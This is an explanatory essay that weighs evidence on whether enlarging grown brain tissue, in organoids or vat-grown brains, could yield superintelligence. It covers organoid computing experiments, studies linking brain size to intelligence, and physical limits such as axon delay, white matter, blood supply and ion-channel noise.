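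*Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* (2026) reports that accuracy on speech rose from about 51% to 78% after training, and that the organoid's functional connections changed. This suggests that the tissue adapted. But the researchers also trained the readout, so the combined score can't be used to tell how much the tissue contributed. The starting accuracy was already about four times the chance level, so a reservoir and readout can perform well above chance before any long period of training.

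A recent experiment on Braille recognition includes the comparison without tissue that reservoir experiments need. In *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) at the University of Bristol used FinalSpark's organoids over the internet. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across each of the 26 Braille letters ten times at each of five depths, which gave 1,300 recordings. Software divided each recording into eight regions and turned each region into pulses for one of an organoid's eight electrodes. It then counted the spikes at each electrode over the next half-second, and a standard classifier used the eight counts to identify the letter.

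Single organoids averaged about 61% accuracy, compared with 3.85% for guessing. When the researchers gave the same pulses to three organoids and combined their responses, accuracy rose to 83%. This result attracted attention when the study appeared in a journal in October 2026. A release from the publisher, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing*, says scientists aren't sure why three organoids did better than one.

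When Liu and colleagues gave the classifier the pulse settings directly, with no organoid involved, it was right 82% of the time. The pulses therefore already contained nearly all the information needed to tell the letters apart. One organoid lost much of that information, and three together preserved about as much as the classifier could use.

Liu and colleagues tested the system's robustness by adding several kinds of noise. The accuracy of the three-organoid system fell to between 68% and 83%, compared with 55% to 67% for the classifier that worked directly from the pulses. They argue that the organoids made the system more robust, but they added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded, so the tissue never had a noisy signal to filter. The test shows that a classifier is more accurate with noisy spike counts than with noisy pulse data, and the three-organoid counts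 contain three separate responses to every letter.

The organoids' activity also had no effect on the input they received next, and the journal version describes the experiment as a study of encoding and decoding, not a direct test of learning or long-term change.

### Does performance rise with the amount of tissue?

The case for reaching superintelligence by enlarging grown tissue requires evidence both that neurons can learn and that more tissue does better at the same task. Ideally, the evidence would also show that performance keeps improving as the tissue grows. The table shows how much tissue each experiment used.

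| Task | Living tissue | Level to beat | Result | How long the change lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | flat culture, about 800,000 to 1 million cells | controls without neurons or without signals about the ball | longer average rallies than these controls | within 20 minutes; no gain from day to day |
| Finding food | flat culture, about 100,000 to 200,000 neurons | 33% correct actions | 53% in the last episode of the best 1% of runs | across two-minute rests |
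| Balancing a pole | mouse organoid, up to several million neurons | 4.4% of cycles with random training | 22.8%, or 45.4% with continuous training | gone after 45 minutes |
| Doom | flat culture, about 200,000 neurons | – | clumsy play | – |
| Identifying speakers | one organoid | 12.5% | 78% | – |
| Braille | one organoid, then three | 3.85% by guessing; 82% without tissue | 61%, then 83% | did not test learning |

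Comparing the rows can't answer the question, because the tasks, cells, electrodes and feedback all differ. If anything, Cortical Labs has moved to more complicated games with fewer cells, from about 800,000 for Pong to 200,000 for Doom, probably thanks to better equipment and software.

Only the Braille experiment compared different amounts of tissue on the same task, and it comes closest to a scaling result. But the three organoids were not connected, so they did not form a larger network. The comparison also changed the amount of data, because three organoids gave the classifier 24 numbers for each letter and one gave it eight. More numbers usually help a classifier if they aren't copies of each other. Liu and colleagues suspect that the organoids also responded in usefully different ways, but they did not measure this directly. A fairer test would compare 24 electrodes on one organoid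 with eight on each of three. Liu and colleagues also did not find out whether a fourth organoid would help or where the benefit would stop.

Larger reservoirs commonly make fewer errors because they give the readout more responses to use. *Minimal approach to neuro-inspired information processing*, for example, plots the error rate for spoken digits against the number of nodes in a non-living reservoir. This effect of size supports using more tissue as a signal processor, but it adds little to the argument for superintelligence because it would apply equally to a larger circuit of resistors and capacitors.

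The number of cells seems to have mattered less than other factors in the closed-loop experiments. Pong cultures did better when the researchers sent them more detailed information about the ball. They did worse when activity was uneven across the array, and no better than controls once the unevenness passed a certain point. In the pole-balancing experiments, the strength of the direct connections between the chosen neurons accounted for about 45% of the variation in the best performance. The food-finding cultures did best with particular pulse settings. The second stage of that experiment seems to have used half as many neurons per culture as the first, but the researchers also changed the electrode layout, the types of neuron and the length of the task, so comparing the stages doesn't show whether the number of neurons mattered.

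Extra tissue may still be useful despite these results. The pole-balancing organoids may have contained millions of neurons, but they received signals about the task through only two neurons and responded through two others. With such a narrow connection, a larger organoid might perform no better even if it were capable of much more. The tasks are also so simple that a few hundred neurons in the right arrangement could probably manage them. Under these conditions, both the existing successes and any future finding that size doesn't help would be weak evidence about the scaling argument.

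A direct test of whether larger cultures learn better looks feasible with current methods. Researchers could grow many cultures at each of several sizes, for example 50,000, 200,000 and 800,000 neurons, from the same batch of cells, with the same cell density and number of electrodes. They would need a fixed code and a task hard enough that the small cultures do poorly. They would also need to tune the pulses separately for each size so that the settings don't favour one. They would have to compare the cultures days after training as well as during it, because a larger network that forgets everything within an hour could not build up knowledge, however quickly it learned.

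## Whether more brain tissue means more intelligence

Nobody has yet tested whether larger cultures of neurons learn better than smaller ones, so the case for adding tissue rests on comparisons of existing brains. Larger brains are only loosely associated with greater ability, both across species and among people, where the size differences are smaller.

### Brains of different species

Brain weight is a poor guide to an animal's intelligence. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* points out that a cow's brain is more than 100 times larger than a mouse's, but the cow isn't any smarter. Biologists tried to improve the comparison by adjusting for body size, since a large body needs more brain to run it. This measure puts humans first, but it fails for other animals. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives the example of capuchin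 monkeys, which rank above gorillas on this measure but are less intelligent.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues think the number of neurons in the cortex is a better guide to intelligence. The table shows their counts for humans and elephants, and later counts for whales. The macaw's neuron count and the brain weights for the human, gorilla and macaw are commonly cited figures.

| Species | Brain weight | Neurons in the cortex |
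|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 kg | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | about 0.5 kg | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 3.2 billion (older estimate: 12.8 billion) |
| Pilot whale | – | over 37 billion by the older method; about 3 billion predicted |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | about 20 g | about 2 billion, in the equivalent region |

On these figures the elephant's cortex weighs twice as much as a human's but has about a third as many neurons. This fits the theory, but supports it less strongly than it seems to. Before counting the elephant's neurons, the group had proposed that ability depends on the combined number in the cortex and the cerebellum, and by that measure the elephant should be far more intelligent than a human. The group then dropped the cerebellum from the theory, which is reasonable, but it means that the elephant count did not confirm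 a prediction.

Primates have so many cortical neurons because their neurons grow very little as brains get larger across species. In most other mammals, species with larger brains also have larger neurons, which take up more room. A milligram of cortical grey matter, the part that contains the neurons' cell bodies, holds about 3,700 neurons in an elephant and 21,000 in a human. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for both patterns. Ten times as many neurons requires a brain about 13 times heavier in primates and about 20 times heavier in other mammals. Scientific American reports that a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kg.

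This is mildly good news for anyone growing tissue from human cells, which would presumably start with primate-sized neurons. But the primate pattern describes species that evolved over millions of years, and the largest primate brain is our own, so we can only guess that neurons would stay small in a brain ten times the size of ours.

### Whales and birds

Whales could be a counterexample to the theory, because by some estimates they have more cortical neurons than humans do. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, reported that the long-finned pilot whale had more than any mammal studied until then, including humans. They used stereology, counting cells in a sample of thin slices and scaling up. If their estimate is right, either pilot whales are much more intelligent than people have recognized or the number of cortical neurons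 is a poor guide to intelligence.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suspected that stereologists had sampled too little of these enormous brains. They cut the cortex from half a minke whale's brain into 148 blocks, ground each block into a uniform suspension and counted the cell nuclei in samples. Doubling the result gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons, a quarter of the earlier estimate for the species. That would give the whale about as many cortical neurons as macaques and baboons have.

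The recount makes the highest whale figures look doubtful, but it covers only one animal, and one of the researchers, Herculano-Houzel, helped to develop both the counting method and the theory. The recount also leaves the pilot whale's number uncertain. If that estimate was too high by the same factor of four, the true figure would be about 9 billion, which is fewer than a human has but three times the prediction.

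Birds are better evidence for the theory. Parrots and crows have brains the size of a walnut, yet they solve problems that many mammals can't. They have no layered cortex, but the equivalent region is densely packed with neurons. A macaw has more than half as many neurons there as a minke whale has in its cortex, although the macaw's brain weighs less than a hundredth as much. So the amount of tissue matters much less than the neurons it contains.

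Even so, the number of cortical neurons can't be the whole explanation, because it varies so much between people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies in which some people had about twice as many as others. In the study with the lowest counts, the range was 7.2 to 14.4 billion. A gorilla's 8 billion falls within that range, yet no gorilla comes close to human language or planning. Some of the spread may be counting error, but the overlap suggests that human and gorilla brains differ in more than their number of neurons.

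### Brain size and test scores in people

People with larger brains tend to do slightly better on intelligence tests. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined results from 194 groups, with more than 26,000 people in total. They found a correlation of 0.24, where 0 would mean that brain size didn't help predict scores and 1 that it predicted them perfectly. Differences in brain size therefore account for about 6% of the variation in scores.

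Earlier reviews put the correlation at 0.33 in 2005, 0.24 in 2015 and 0.40 in 2017. The higher figures came from fewer studies and included corrections for samples in which people's scores varied unusually little. Pietschnig and colleagues tried 432 reasonable combinations of data and method and got results from 0.10 to 0.37. The correlation was 0.31 with better tests and 0.19 with weaker ones, so 0.24 may be somewhat low for intelligence itself. But published results were higher than unpublished ones, and results have declined over time. A figure between 0.2 and 0.3 seems about right.

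### Whether a larger brain causes higher scores

Brain size and intelligence could be correlated even if extra tissue does not raise intelligence. For example, a well-fed child in a prosperous home might have both a larger brain and better test scores. Comparing siblings removes many of these differences between families.

In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) found correlations within families of 0.18 in a sample of 1,022 people and 0.19 in another of 2,698, where they used head circumference instead of brain volume. This suggests that most of the ordinary correlation between brain size and intelligence persists within families. In *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues (2000) found a correlation of essentially zero, but their study deserves much less weight because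 it compared only 36 pairs of siblings, which makes the result compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3.

Siblings can still differ in ways that affect both brain size and test scores, so researchers have also looked at genes. If a larger brain raises intelligence, DNA variants that enlarge the brain should usually raise scores too. Variants that raise scores need not enlarge the brain, because they could work in other ways, such as by changing synapses. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 of the sites in the genome most clearly linked to brain volume affected volume and intelligence in the same direction, but only 151 of the 243 sites linked to intelligence (62%) did.

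They add that the pattern weakens in larger studies, and suggest that brain volume may only be a proxy for the real cause, possibly the number of neurons in critical regions.

Other genetic studies find effects in both directions. Korologou-Linden, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*, estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the volume inside the skull raises cognitive ability by 0.22 standard deviations, and that the same increase in ability raises that volume by 0.40 in children. Higher ability seems unlikely to enlarge a child's skull that much. More likely, some variants affect the brain and intelligence separately, which would distort estimates in both directions. When the researchers removed variants that seemed to affect the brain more directly, the apparent effect of ability on cortical area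 in one adult age group shrank to 0.07, which is not clearly different from zero.

The combined evidence makes it likely that something about having a larger brain raises intelligence slightly. It doesn't show that the extra tissue itself is the cause, which anyone trying to build a superintelligence from grown brain tissue would need to know.

### Larger neurons and a wider cortex

Some researchers have looked for finer details that matter more than volume. In 2018 Natalia Goriounova and colleagues in Amsterdam studied healthy tissue that surgeons had removed from the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, to reach diseased areas beneath. Patients with higher IQs tended to have a thicker cortex there and neurons with longer and more branched dendrites, the fibres that receive signals. Their neurons could also keep firing faster during heavy activity. Dendrite size accounted for about 25%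 of the variation in IQ.

That is four times the figure for brain volume, but it comes from a few dozen patients. The first brain-scan study of healthy men, which had 20 participants, also suggested about 25% for brain volume.

The finding seems to conflict with the comparisons between species, because neurons with larger dendrites take up more space, so fewer fit in a given volume. Both results would make sense if intelligence depends on the number of useful connections, which a brain can increase by having more neurons or more connections per neuron.

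Cortical thickness has been a weaker predictor of intelligence in large samples. Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, studied 11,289 volunteers in Britain and found that people with a larger cortical surface area did better on a short reasoning test. Average thickness was only very weakly related to scores, and they found no genetic evidence that a thicker cortex raises intelligence. If this is right, someone enlarging a cortex should expand its surface rather than thicken it.

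### What doubling a brain would add

A simple calculation shows how far these results could take a builder. Suppose that the whole correlation is causal and that the relationship is a straight line. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so:

IQ points gained = correlation × 15 × (added volume ÷ standard deviation of volume)

In Chou and colleagues' sample, the average cortical area was 1,689 square centimetres, with a standard deviation of 159. If volume varies by about the same proportion, doubling a brain adds 10.6 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.24, the gain is 0.24 × 15 × 10.6, or about 38 IQ points.

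| Correlation | Where it comes from | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | lowest estimate by Pietschnig and colleagues | 16 points |
| 0.18 | siblings, Lee and colleagues | 29 points |
| 0.24 | main estimate by Pietschnig and colleagues | 38 points |
| 0.33 | 2005 review | 53 points |
| 0.40 | 2017 review | 64 points |

Even on generous assumptions, doubling the brain's size would raise an average person's score by 38 points to 138, which is bright but far from superintelligent. About one person in 180 already scores that high with a brain of ordinary size. Reaching Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations above average would require a brain nearly four times the normal size.

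The assumptions are also unsound. Nearly everyone's brain is within about 30% of the average size, so the data cover less than a third of the way to a brain twice the average size. Almost any curve looks straight over such a short stretch. The benefit could level off just beyond the human range, and Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that he expects diminishing returns. It could also accelerate, though there is less reason to expect that.

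The rule predicts poorly even within the human range. Men in the British sample had about 11% more cortical surface than women, in keeping with their larger bodies. The rule predicts they would score about 4 IQ points higher, but the gap on one short test taken by volunteers was equivalent to about 2. Tissue that comes with a larger body may add little to intelligence.

Evidence from people with megalencephaly, a condition in which the brain is far larger than normal, is also discouraging. They often have seizures or intellectual disability. Their cases show that a brain can grow much larger without getting any better at thinking. They don't show that size itself is harmful, because the mutations that cause the condition also disturb the brain's development in other ways.

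The scale is also a problem, because an IQ score measures how someone ranks among other people. Nobody knows what a score of 250 would mean, since there is nobody to compare it with.

### Algernon's law

If more brain tissue helps, why don't people already have more of it? Algernon's law, as Benson-Tilsen puts it in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, is that if evolution could have made a change to the human brain and didn't, the change probably doesn't help people leave more descendants. The law is named after Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant for a short time. By this reasoning, a change that would raise intelligence either has some drawback or was one that evolution had no way of reaching.

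The law is a good reason to distrust simple improvements, such as a drug that makes everyone cleverer at no cost. It is a weaker objection to making the brain larger, because some of the costs of size are well known and have nothing to do with thinking:

- A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal.
- The brain uses about 20% of an adult's resting energy, and 65% of a newborn's, which mattered a great deal when food was scarce.
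- A heavy skull needs a strong neck to carry it and is easier to injure.

A brain in a vat avoids all of these. Benson-Tilsen adds that people can use things evolution never had, such as metal wires and mechanical cooling, and may value intelligence more than having many descendants.

Brain tissue grown in a vat would still have the internal problems that come with size. A larger brain needs more wiring, its signals take longer to cross it, and its heat is harder to remove. Growth may also raise the risk of cancer. *Genetic variants for head size share genes and pathways with cancer* reports that, in the DNA of more than 80,000 people, many of the variants linked to head size lay near genes involved in cancer. Evolution may have limited brain size partly because the signals that enlarge the brain also encourage tumours, which would be a problem in a vat too.

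Human evolution can also support the case for growing more brain tissue. Our ancestors' brains expanded greatly despite the disadvantages of larger brains, so the extra tissue must have been useful. Schoenemann and colleagues make this argument even though they found no correlation between brain size and intelligence among siblings, because a very small advantage can drive a large change over enough generations. But natural selection acted on whole brains that already worked, and each enlargement came with the development needed to use it.

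### What extra neurons need

When a child inherits genes for a larger brain, the extra neurons develop with blood vessels, glia and connections, and years of learning shape them along with the rest of the brain. Studies of brain size can't separate the effect of the neurons from the effect of everything that comes with them. Someone who adds grown tissue has to provide the blood vessels, glia, connections and learning deliberately.

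Connections between distant brain regions seem to be especially important. Scientific American describes a 2009 study by Martijn van den Heuvel in which people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate steps had higher IQs. In another study that year, of 29 people, those with faster and more direct communication between brain areas had better working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once. These are correlations in small samples, but they support Benson-Tilsen's worry that long-range communication, rather than the number of neurons, may limit thinking. If so, a litre of extra cortex with poor connections might add almost nothing to intelligence. *Beyond a bigger brain* found that several structural measures together, including total volume, accounted for only about 20% of the variation in general ability.

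Neurons also have to be in a part of the brain where they can contribute to intelligence. Most of an elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, and Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that they help it control its trunk and communicate with very low sounds.

Experience can change IQ scores without adding brain tissue. Average scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during much of the twentieth century, probably because of schooling, health and familiarity with abstract problems. Over a hundred years that comes to about 30 points, a little less than the calculation gives for doubling the brain, though brains did not double in size. Researchers disagree about how much of the rise reflects a real gain in intelligence.

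Researchers would have to add tissue to a brain and compare it with similar brains without the addition to find out what extra tissue does by itself. The closest experiments so far put human cells into mouse brains and changed how the mice learned, but they altered the kind of cell as well as the amount of tissue.

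## Physical limits on a very large biological brain

Even if extra tissue makes a brain more intelligent, wiring, signalling and blood supply become harder to manage as the brain grows. None of these problems sets a sharp maximum size, but some get worse quickly, and the slowness of axons is the hardest to avoid.

### Slow axons

The conduction delay is the time a signal takes to travel along an axon:

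delay = distance ÷ speed

*Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size* (Karbowski, 2009) gives a signal speed of 2.3 metres per second for an unmyelinated axon one micrometre wide. Most axons in grey matter are thinner and carry signals at about 1 metre per second, while small myelinated axons carry them at about 10 metres per second. A human brain reshaped into a ball would be nearly 14 cm wide, so a signal would take about 14 milliseconds to cross it through small myelinated axons and about 140 milliseconds through the thin grey matter axons.

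Thicker axons carry signals faster but take up more space. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (Karbowski, 2014) explains that the speed of an unmyelinated axon rises only with the square root of its width. Doubling the speed therefore requires an axon four times as wide, which has 16 times the volume for the same length and uses about four times the energy. The speed of a myelinated axon is nearly proportional to its width, so doubling it requires only about twice the width and four times the volume.

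Even with myelin, making every long axon thicker can be self-defeating. Wen and Chklovskii (2005), in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, modelled a brain in which each of N neurons sends one long axon to a distant region. If these axons fill most of the brain, its width, L, depends on their width, D:

L³ ≈ N × L × D², so L ≈ D × √N

In the model, signal speed and the distance signals travel are both proportional to the width of the axons, so the delay depends only on the number of neurons. For the roughly 10 billion neurons of the human cortex, the model gives a delay of about 20 milliseconds, which is meant to be right only to within a factor of ten. A hundred times as many neurons would make the delay ten times longer.

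*Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most axons are about as wide in large brains as in small ones, but that large brains also have a small number of very thick ones. The widest axon the researchers found in a human brain was 9 micrometres across and should carry signals at roughly 45 metres per second. A large grown brain could have some fast routes like this, but most of its long connections would be slow.

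### White matter grows faster than grey

A larger brain also needs more long-distance wiring for each bit of grey matter. Karbowski's 2009 paper uses a formula that Zhang and Sejnowski fitted to mammals in 2000, with both volumes in cubic centimetres:

white matter = 0.166 × (grey matter)^1.23

The table starts from 680 cubic centimetres of grey matter in the human cortex and extends the formula to larger brains. It models each brain as a sphere with signals travelling at 10 metres per second.

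| Cortical grey matter | Share that is white matter | Width | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 43% | 13 cm | 13 ms |
| 10 times human | 56% | 31 cm | 31 ms |
| 100 times human | 68% | 74 cm | 74 ms |
| 1,000 times human | 78% | 1.8 m | 180 ms |

The largest existing brain, the sperm whale's, weighs about 10 kg. Every row after the first describes a bigger brain than that, so the exact percentages are guesses. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* found an exponent of 1.18 in monkeys and apes, including humans, with a plausible range of 1.06 to 1.30. Using 1.18 lowers the figure in the last row from 78% to 72%.

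Later work has also cast doubt on a single formula for all mammals. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* concludes that white matter does not scale universally with grey matter, and *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* finds separate patterns in rodents and primates.

This matters for a builder because it suggests that the amount of white matter depends on how a brain is wired, not just on its size. But *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compared 14 primate species and again found that white matter grew faster than grey matter.

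### Heat

A large object usually has trouble getting rid of heat, because its volume grows faster than its surface. A brain mostly avoids this problem because blood carries heat away from the inside. For tissue well below the surface, Karbowski's formula amounts to:

temperature above that of the blood = heat produced per litre ÷ (heat capacity of blood × blood flow per litre)

A large brain is no hotter at its centre than a small one, whatever its width, if each additional litre of tissue comes with its own share of blood flow. Karbowski calculated that deep brain tissue in most mammals should be only 0.1 to 0.2 °C warmer than the blood, which agrees with measurements. That calculation used 5.5 watts for the human cortex. With the usual figure of about 20 watts for the whole brain, the difference is still less than half a degree. Brain damage begins only at around 42 °C.

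Cooling a very large brain depends on supplying it with enough blood. A spherical brain one metre wide would have a volume of 524 litres, nearly 390 times that of a human brain. At the human rate of blood flow per litre of tissue, it would need about 280 litres of blood a minute, whereas a resting human heart pumps about five. Industrial pumps can easily move that much liquid, but the vessels that distribute it take up room.

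### Blood vessels

The best-known attempt to calculate how much room blood vessels need is *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, a mid-1990s paper by a group led by the telecoms engineer Peter Cochrane. Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick imagined doubling a brain's width by putting eight brains together. Blood then has to reach the point in the middle where their main vessels meet, so the larger brain needs an extra artery and an extra vein. These carry eight times as much blood as the main vessels of each smaller brain, so they need eight times the cross-section if the blood moves no faster.

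In general, the flow a brain needs grows with the cube of its width, and so does the total cross-section of its main vessels. Their length grows with the width too. The volume of the vessels therefore grows with the fourth power of the width, while the volume of the brain grows only with the cube, which gives:

share of the brain taken up by vessels ≈ 1/14 × (width ÷ human width)

Cochrane and colleagues put the share of a human brain's volume taken up by blood vessels at 1/14. Three doublings of the brain's width would raise that share to 8/14, or 57%. The researchers concluded that blood supply limits the working part of a brain to about 250 times its present volume. A one-metre brain would be just inside this limit, and vessels would take up about half its volume.

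Karbowski reports that capillaries fill only 1 to 2% of the cortex in mammals of all sizes, which shows that they don't crowd out neurons in larger brains. Cochrane's argument is about the large vessels that feed the capillaries, so this finding doesn't refute it.

The assumption of constant speed is more questionable, because blood normally flows faster in wide vessels than in narrow ones. Doubling its speed would halve the cross-section needed. Cochrane and colleagues found that pressure was not a serious limit at the speeds they assumed. They calculated that drag in the vessels would use up at most 7.2 kilopascals in a brain of any size, and a human heart produces about 13. A pump could therefore help to move blood faster, which would loosen the vessel limit but not remove it.

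### Why axons can't shrink much

A builder might try to fit more neurons into the same space by making their axons thinner. The obstacle is noise. The channels that let ions through an axon's membrane are tiny protein valves, and random thermal motion sometimes opens one at the wrong moment. In a wide axon this hardly matters, because many channels act together and their errors average out:

relative noise ≈ 1 ÷ √(number of channels)

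A thinner axon has fewer ion channels, and a single channel that opens by accident can set off a false spike. Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at widths of about 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but the neuron would need more energy to operate them.

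Karbowski's 2009 paper cites a minimum axon width of 0.1 micrometres, set by noise, and calculates that heat would become dangerous only at about 0.026 micrometres. Noise therefore stops axons from shrinking before heat does. A typical axon in the cortex is about 0.3 micrometres wide, so there is little to gain from shrinking it. If everything in grey matter could shrink to half its width, distances would halve but signals would slow by about 30%, so delays would be only about 30% shorter.

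### Cochrane's best size for a brain

Cochrane and colleagues combined several of these limits to find the best size for a brain. They measured intelligence by how much stored memory a brain can compare with incoming information in a given time. Each synapse counts as one memory element, and a comparison is complete only when the signal has had time to reach every synapse.

A signal spreads through the brain in steps, taking about 2 milliseconds at each synapse. If each element connects to many others, the signal needs fewer steps to reach everything, but the extra connections make the brain larger and the journey longer. For M elements with I connections each:

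number of steps = log M ÷ log I

number of paths = I × M ÷ 2

The brain's width grows with the cube root of the number of paths. Cochrane and colleagues worked through three examples with 10^15 synapses and signals travelling at 10 metres per second. Two of their published widths don't follow from their rule, so the table also gives corrected widths.

| Design | Connections per element | Steps | Time at synapses | Published width | Corrected width | Corrected crossing time |
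|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 2 | 50 | 100 ms | 1.25 cm | 0.6 cm | 0.6 ms |
| Normal | 10,000 | 4 | 8 ms | 10 cm | 10 cm | 10 ms |
| Fully connected | 10^15 | 1 | 2 ms | 100 m | 460 m | 46 s |

Even with the corrections, the normal brain is much faster than the other two, taking about 18 milliseconds in total. The binary brain is tiny, but its signals have to pass through too many steps. The fully connected brain is so large that its signals spend nearly all their time travelling.

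Cochrane and colleagues inferred that the human brain has about 10,000 connections per element because this makes the time at synapses roughly equal to the travel time. But making the two equal doesn't minimize their total. With 1,000 connections, the same formulas give five steps, a smaller brain and a shorter total of 14.6 milliseconds. The difference is modest, and Cochrane and colleagues say that a wide range of designs do almost equally well.

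They also considered enlarging the brain to allow faster axons. Doubling signal speed takes four times the volume, which makes the brain about 1.6 times as wide. Signals then travel twice as fast but 1.6 times as far, for a net gain of about 25%. Extra blood vessels reduce that gain to 15%, and at eight times the volume the brain performs 12% worse than at its present size. The best brain in their model has about twice the volume of ours, which performs only 20 to 30% below that optimum. Their conclusion puts the human brain within 10 to 20% of its maximum.

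### Does the argument hold up?

Cochrane and colleagues get several facts about brains wrong. They give the human brain's power as 50 watts, more than twice the usual estimate, and its width as 10 cm, which is too small. They also say that only dolphins and whales have larger brains than humans, which leaves out elephants. These errors have little effect on their argument. Power, for example, matters only for heat, which isn't the main constraint even at 50 watts.

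Their figure of 90% for white matter is more important, because the true share is about half. Thickening the axons therefore enlarges the brain by less than they calculated. But their calculation also ignores the extra length that axons need in a larger brain. With both errors corrected and blood vessels ignored, the brain would be about 3.5 times its present volume, and signals would cross it about 30% faster. That gain is close to the original 25%, so the claim that faster axons bring little benefit still holds.

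The larger problem is that they use the extra volume for speed instead of more memory. Suppose a builder keeps the axons as they are and adds synapses in proportion to volume. A brain with 100 times the volume would be about 4.6 times as wide, so a signal would take about 4.6 times as long to cross it, but it would reach 100 times as many memory elements. By their measure of intelligence, that brain would score more than 20 times as high as ours, before allowing for extra white matter and blood vessels. Their small optimum therefore depends heavily on how they chose to use the added tissue.

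The larger brain would not necessarily be 20 times as intelligent, because the number of memory comparisons per second doesn't measure how well the memories are organised or what the brain does with a match. A computer searching a huge database can make an enormous number of comparisons without understanding anything. If the measure is a poor guide to intelligence, it can't support an argument for or against a large brain.

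A brain also probably doesn't need every signal to be able to reach every part of it. Wen and Chklovskii estimated that if every neuron in the human cortex connected directly to every other, signals would take seconds to arrive. They found that about 10,000 neurons can be fully connected with delays of around a millisecond. That is roughly the number in a cortical column, a small cluster of neurons that work closely together. The brain links these dense clusters with a much sparser set of long axons, which keeps its longest delays to tens of milliseconds. Because much of its work can stay local, a longer journey across the whole brain doesn't slow everything down.

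Cochrane and the Scientific American article both start from the same trade-off between speed and space, but Cochrane draws a stronger conclusion. The article considers enlarging the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the brain's two halves, enough to keep a larger brain equally well connected and equally fast. The larger bundle would push the halves so far apart that the benefit would disappear. Laughlin expected diminishing returns rather than a hard limit, which seems a fairer reading of the evidence than Cochrane's best size of twice our own.

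### Which limits a vat removes

Growing a brain in a vat removes the limits set by the birth canal, the skull and the food supply. The vat also protects a heavy brain from the sudden knocks that Cochrane and colleagues thought would endanger it, and liquid can support its weight.

Animals have to work hard to feed a large brain. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later version of the same article, reports that great apes may spend up to eight hours a day foraging to feed brains of 20 to 40 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could feed more neurons only because they learned to cook. A brain one metre across that used as much energy per litre as a human brain would need about 8 kilowatts, or about 160,000 kilocalories a day, which a company could afford to supply as sugar.

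Growing a brain in a vat would not make its neurons faster. Spikes would still last about a millisecond, synapses would still take a millisecond or two to transmit a signal, and axons would carry signals at the same speed. In a brain one metre across, a signal travelling at 10 metres per second would take 100 milliseconds to cross. A thought that needed ten crossings would take at least a second, compared with about 0.14 seconds in a human brain.

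This delay might be acceptable, since a person who took seven times as long over each thought but had much better thoughts would still be a great scientist. It would be more harmful if distant regions had to coordinate closely. Many neuroscientists think that brain regions cooperate partly through shared rhythms, some at about 40 cycles a second. A cycle at that rate lasts 25 milliseconds, so a signal that took 100 milliseconds would arrive four cycles late. Nobody knows whether a brain that grew up with such delays could adapt to them.

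### Joining brain-sized units

A builder could grow many units of ordinary size and link them with electronics or optical fibre, instead of growing one enormous brain. Natural brains do something similar on a smaller scale. Karbowski estimates that two neurons have about a one in a million chance of being directly connected in the human cortex, compared with about seven in 10,000 in the mouse cortex. Yet a signal can get from one cortical area to another in about two steps on average, almost regardless of brain size. *How axon and dendrite branching are guided* suggests that long delays may favour this kind of organisation, with related memories and skills in local clusters.

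Optical links would remove nearly all the delay that comes from distance:

| Link one metre long | Speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Thin axon without myelin | about 1 m/s | 1 second |
| Small myelinated axon | about 10 m/s | 100 ms |
| Thickest human axon found | about 45 m/s | 22 ms |
| Optical fibre | about 200,000 km/s | 5 billionths of a second |

The whole journey would take longer than the time in the last row. Electronics would need about a millisecond to detect a spike, and the receiving neuron would need another millisecond or so to fire. If the electrodes were only on the surface of each unit, the signal might also have to travel up to 7 cm through tissue at each end, adding about 14 milliseconds in all. The total would then be around 16 milliseconds, similar to the time needed to cross a single human brain.

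The units could then be in different cities, because light in a fibre covers about 2,800 km in the 14 milliseconds a signal takes to cross a human brain.

The modular design also uses space better. A solid brain one metre wide would have about 215 times as much cortical grey matter as a human brain, if the white-matter formula holds at that size. A container of the same size could hold about 250 human-sized brains, packed at random, with about a third of the space left for pipes and cables. Each would need only the white matter and blood vessels of an ordinary brain.

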